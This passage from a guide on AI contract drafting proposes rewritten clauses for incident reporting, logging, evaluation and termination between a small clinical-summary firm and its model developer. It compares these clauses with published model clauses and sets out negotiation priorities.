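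Over time, the firm can improve its alternatives by keeping a second model tested and ready. The initial testing would cost $300,000 and keeping the model ready perhaps another $60,000 a year, which is too much if the only aim is to avoid evaluations that cost $80,000 a year. But a second model would also protect the firm against outages, price rises and sudden suspensions. A firm that can switch in a week will find it harder to prove economic duress, because it had a reasonable alternative, but it is also much less likely to need that argument.

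## Writing a condition that will hold

A deployer that can't get a condition removed may still get it rewritten. The developer has reason to agree, because the deployer could use the gaps in the sample clause to argue its side in a dispute, and a judge could rely on them to refuse an order. The replacement below is invented, like the original, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law. It keeps all three duties but narrows the evaluation right considerably.

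### Incident reports

Part (b) requires the firm to "report any Serious Incident to Developer within 72 hours of becoming aware of it". Stronger wording would be:

> 1. "Serious Incident" means an event in which a person dies or suffers serious harm to health, and an output of the Model is reasonably likely to have contributed. Serious harm is harm that threatens life, causes lasting impairment or requires hospital treatment. Events with the same apparent cause are one Serious Incident, but Customer shall update its report if the cause harms anyone else.
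>
> 2. Customer shall send a first report to [safety address] within 72 hours after an employee responsible for safety, complaints or engineering learns of facts that suggest a Serious Incident. Customer shall require the organisations that use its product to report such facts to it promptly.
>
> 3. The first report shall cover the items in the attached form. Customer shall mark each item known, estimated or unknown, and shall not identify any patient. It shall send a fuller report within 10 more days. A redacted copy of a report to a public authority is enough.
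>
> 4. Developer shall keep reports confidential, but may give authorities what the law requires and may warn other customers without identifying Customer or any patient.
>
> 5. A report is not an admission of fault. Developer shall not use it as evidence against Customer, except to prove when Customer reported. Customer need not disclose legal advice or documents it prepared for litigation.

The original trigger depends on whether the model led to the harm, which the firm is unlikely to know within 72 hours. It is easier to judge whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the model did. That test comes from the Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, sample clauses from October 2024 for businesses that contract under English law. Paragraph 1 also settles how to count repeated failures, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The paragraph excludes near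 misses, although Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track them systematically. A firm with 60 employees would struggle to investigate every odd summary, so a voluntary reporting channel seems better for near misses.

The new wording on when the 72 hours start protects both sides. Under the original, the firm could argue that it was not "aware" until its managers had confirmed the facts, while the developer could argue that an email to a sales assistant on Friday night was enough. The duty to bind hospitals matters just as much, because the 72 hours can't start until a hospital tells the firm.

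A short first report makes the deadline realistic. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that initial reports ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, and that the description cover what the system did without trying to explain why. For the missing allergy, the form might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Left a drug allergy out of a summary of a patient's record | Known |
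| Harm | One patient in intensive care | Known |
| Date of the summary | Sunday or early Monday | Estimated |
| Versions | Version numbers of the model and the firm's product | Known |
| Suspected cause | The model, or the firm's code for shortening records | Unknown |
| Others at risk | Up to 11 hospitals that use the same version | Estimated |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standard reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, to protect privacy. An entry such as "medication error, hospital treatment" would protect the patient, but it wouldn't help an engineer find the fault. The redraft therefore gives the developer a short description and limits what the developer can pass on. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also warns that companies may report less if they fear exposing their intellectual property, which is another reason for paragraph 4.

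Paragraph 5 binds only the developer and the firm, so a patient who sues can still ask a court for the report. A court may also decide that the firm gave up privilege by sharing legal advice, regardless of the contract's terms.

### Logs

Part (a) only requires the firm to "keep logs of its use of the Model for 30 days". The replacement specifies what the logs contain, who holds them and when the firm deletes them:

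> 6. For each request, Customer shall record the time, the versions of the Model and of Customer's product, the settings, the prompt, the output, any tool calls and any errors. It may replace personal data with a reference that lets the organisation that supplied the data find the original.
>
> 7. Customer shall keep prompts, outputs and tool calls for 30 days and the other fields for six months, in storage that it controls and that reveals any alteration. It shall delete each record within seven days after the period for that record ends.
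>
> 8. After a Serious Incident, or after a written request that identifies a suspected Serious Incident, Customer shall keep the relevant logs until the investigation or any dispute ends. It shall give Developer the extracts reasonably needed to investigate, without personal data.

The fields largely follow the monitoring guidelines of Sidhu and colleagues. "Settings" includes details such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Ezell and colleagues want such details in incident reports so that investigators can try to reproduce the failure.

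The two periods are a compromise between privacy and evidence. If a hospital discovers an injury after two months, the firm can still tell which version of the model wrote the summary, but its logs no longer contain the patient's text. The hospital may have the summary in its own files. The firm can also promise hospitals that it will delete prompts and outputs by day 37 unless there is an investigation or dispute.

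Storage that reveals alterations matters because the firm holds the evidence, and the firm and the developer may each blame the other for the missing allergy. One cheap method is to give each log entry a *hash*, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. The firm could recompute them all, so it should send the developer the last code of each day. The developer could later use that code to detect a rewritten log, and the code itself doesn't reveal what the logs contain.

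### Evaluation

Part (c) lets the developer, "or a person Developer appoints", evaluate the deployed system "up to twice a year". It needs the most work:

> Developer may have Customer's product evaluated after a Serious Incident, or if it has other reasonable grounds to suspect that the product uses the Model dangerously, but no more than once in any 12 months. Developer shall give 20 business days' written notice, or five if people remain at risk, stating its reasons and the planned tests. An independent evaluator, who does not compete with Customer and has signed a confidentiality agreement, shall test how the product builds prompts, checks outputs and presents them to users. Customer shall provide a working copy without real patients' data. Developer shall pay the evaluator and Customer's reasonable costs, unless the evaluation finds a material breach. Both parties shall receive the same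 report.

Requiring an incident or reasonable suspicion gives the developer a much better answer if a court asks why the developer needs an inspection. It also reduces the firm's costs. The original allows two evaluations a year at $40,000 each. If the chance of an event that justifies an evaluation is 10% a year, the expected cost falls from $80,000 to $4,000, even if the developer reimburses nothing.

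The frequency and the rule on costs resemble the audit terms in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Under those clauses, a public body may audit its supplier once a calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification. The public body pays the auditor, and it pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds that the supplier has failed to perform its obligations.

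A developer could reasonably object that it wants to find faults before they hurt anyone. The firm could then offer one extra evaluation after a major redesign, as the Commission's clauses do. The developer might also object that a copy filled with invented patients won't show the fault. The firm can usually recreate the record that caused the problem, changing the name, dates and other identifying details.

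### Making compliance more likely

The last part of the redraft is mostly about incentives:

> 13. These duties exist to prevent injuries. Developer shall use what it learns through them only for that purpose and to enforce them.
>
> 14. If Customer breaches these duties, Developer shall give it 10 business days to fix the breach. After that, Developer may suspend the affected product, and after 30 more days it may terminate. It may suspend immediately only to prevent imminent serious harm, and terminate immediately only if Customer deliberately hid a Serious Incident.
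>
> 15. Developer shall not penalise Customer for an incident that Customer reported on time. For six months after the report, Developer shall not terminate the contract without a reason.
>
> 16. Customer need not disclose what the law forbids it to disclose. It shall disclose the rest, seek any permission that would make disclosure lawful and, if it lawfully can, tell Developer which rule applies.
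>
> 17. Developer shall acknowledge each report within two business days, preserve any logs it has of the affected requests and tell Customer within 20 days whether it has found a fault in the Model. It shall warn Customer within 72 hours of learning that a fault in the Model could cause a Serious Incident in Customer's product, even if it learned this from another customer. If Developer breaches this paragraph, Customer may terminate the contract and recover prepaid fees.

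The stated purpose helps the developer show a legitimate interest if the firm challenges the clause, and it stops the developer's product team from mining reports for ideas.

The Society for Computers & Law's clauses allow immediate suspension for a material breach of listed terms, followed by 30 days to fix it. For software that hospitals use every day, the time to fix the breach should come before any suspension, because a week without service could do more harm than a missing log.

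*Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation rules as evidence that a reporting duty can coexist with a policy of not punishing the people who report. Those rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details. The comparison is imperfect, because aviation law mainly protects individuals such as pilots, whereas the firm would depend on a promise from its supplier. That promise would also give the firm little protection if the developer could still terminate on 30 days' notice without a reason, so paragraph 15 limits that right too.

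Paragraph 15 could substantially increase the firm's incentive to report. In the earlier calculation, reporting cost the firm $60,000, of which $20,000 came from the risk of suspension. Without that risk, and with damages at the cap, reporting would become cheaper than hiding an incident at a detection rate of 9% instead of 13%.

The developer's own duties in paragraph 17 fill a gap in the AI Act. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points out that Article 73 does not require companies in the chain to cooperate in investigating an incident. He recommends that each side send some information unprompted and provide other information on request. Warnings have to be sent unprompted, because a firm can't ask about a fault that only another customer has seen. He also recommends that contracts plan for a supplier that cannot or will not provide what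 the other side needs, which is the reason for including the right to leave.

### Signs that a clause will fail

A lawyer can often spot a bad access condition without knowing which law governs it.

| Wording | What is likely to go wrong |
|---|---|
| "Report any incident" | The firm can't tell whether a misspelled name counts, so it reports everything or almost nothing |
| "Report the root cause within 24 hours" | Nobody knows the cause yet, so every report is late or a guess |
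| "Report serious incidents promptly" | Without a named recipient, the firm can say that telling the hospital was enough |
| "Keep adequate logs" | A judge can't write a precise order to enforce it |
| "Provide all records on request" | The firm would have to break secrecy laws, so it refuses |
| "Comply with our safety policy as amended" | A later version adds duties that the firm never expected |
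| "We may terminate after any serious incident" | The firm has a strong reason to stay silent |

### Published model clauses

None of the main published sets of clauses fits the sample firm's contract with its developer exactly.

The Society for Computers & Law's clauses come closest on incident reports. Both parties must notify each other as soon as possible and cooperate in the investigation. The deployer is liable for an incident only if it was careless, and the provider must send the deployer copies of relevant reports to authorities. A separate monitoring clause favours the provider, because the deployer must let it systematically collect and analyse relevant data. The drafting notes suggest that the deployer ask for confidentiality and a limit on how the provider uses the data.

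These clauses use the AI Act's terms, so they would suit the firm's contracts with hospitals, in which the firm is the provider. To use them with the model's developer, the firm would have to redefine the parties and make clear that "AI Solution" means the model.

The European Commission's clauses protect public buyers. The supplier keeps the logs under its control and hands them over when the contract ends. The buyer has to give the supplier information it needs to manage risks only if the supplier requests it and it isn't confidential. The clauses don't require the buyer to report incidents to the supplier. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* also describes a template for systems that are not high-risk. A public hospital could use the high-risk version to demand a yearly audit of the supplier. If the hospital agreed, the supplier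 could then offer the audit report to the developer in place of a second evaluation.

The AI Office may recommend voluntary terms under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, but it does not appear to have published any, and in June 2026 Schnurr still described them as only a possibility. If the sample firm's product is high-risk, such terms could suit both the firm and its developer, and would probably favour the firm. They might also cover incident reports to the developer, because Schnurr wants suppliers to hear about incidents that their products influenced.

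On October 29, 2026, the European Commission also published its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, which includes a contract for voluntary data sharing. Its drafters designed the contract to satisfy the Data Act's rules on unfair terms, and the firm could adapt it for handing over log extracts. The accompanying cloud clauses require the provider to notify its customer of significant incidents, which is the reverse of part (b). Taylor Wessing notes that the parties can change or ignore the cloud clauses.

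| Clauses | Side they favour | Reports from deployer to developer? | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society for Computers & Law | Fairly balanced on incidents; the provider on monitoring data | Yes, if the parties adapt them | Trigger and mutual notice |
| European Commission, for public buyers | Buyer | No | Audit frequency and costs |
| AI Office | Probably the firm | Unknown, as none appear to exist yet | Nothing yet |
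| European Commission, for the Data Act | Depends on the contract; the cloud clauses mainly protect the customer | No | Handing over log extracts |

### What the deployer should ask for

A small firm should not send the developer all 17 paragraphs and expect a reply. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. The sample firm should raise its points in this order:

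1. *Patients' records.* The firm can't lawfully promise access without the hospitals' approval, so this is the hardest request for the developer to dismiss.
2. *Sudden suspension.* Losing the model overnight could cost the firm its hospitals.
3. *Evaluation without cause.* This is the most expensive duty in an ordinary year.
4. *Use of reports against the firm.* This matters most if a patient sues.
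5. *The clock and the contents of the first report.* The firm could live with the original wording if it had to.

Logging can wait, because it costs little.

The firm should make its request before anyone accepts the terms, since the EU Data Act's protection depends on an attempt to negotiate. A short email is enough: "Please delete part (c), or add that we may provide a test copy without patients' data. Our hospitals do not allow access to live records." If the developer gives no contact for negotiations, the firm can send the same text through the sales form or as a support request. It should keep:

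- the email, with its date, and any reply, including an automatic one;
- a copy of the terms and the order page as they stood that day;
- the hospitals' written objections;
- a note of the other models it considered, with the cost and time needed to switch;
- the name of the person who accepted the terms, and when.

If the developer won't remove part (c), the firm should ask for a side letter that limits it. This may be easier for the developer to grant than a change to its standard terms. The letter should allow a test copy, exclude competitors as evaluators and require 20 business days' notice. Both sides should sign it, and it should state that it prevails over the standard terms, including later versions. In return for accepting evaluations, the firm could also ask for the developer's test results on medical summaries. This request is comparable to Perez's proposal that deployers get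 access to the documented testing procedures for the systems they operate.

If the developer refuses even a side letter, the firm can state in writing, before it accepts, that it understands part (c) to allow a test copy. A California court may consider that message when interpreting an ambiguous clause, but an English court would normally disregard it because English law excludes negotiations as evidence of what a contract means.
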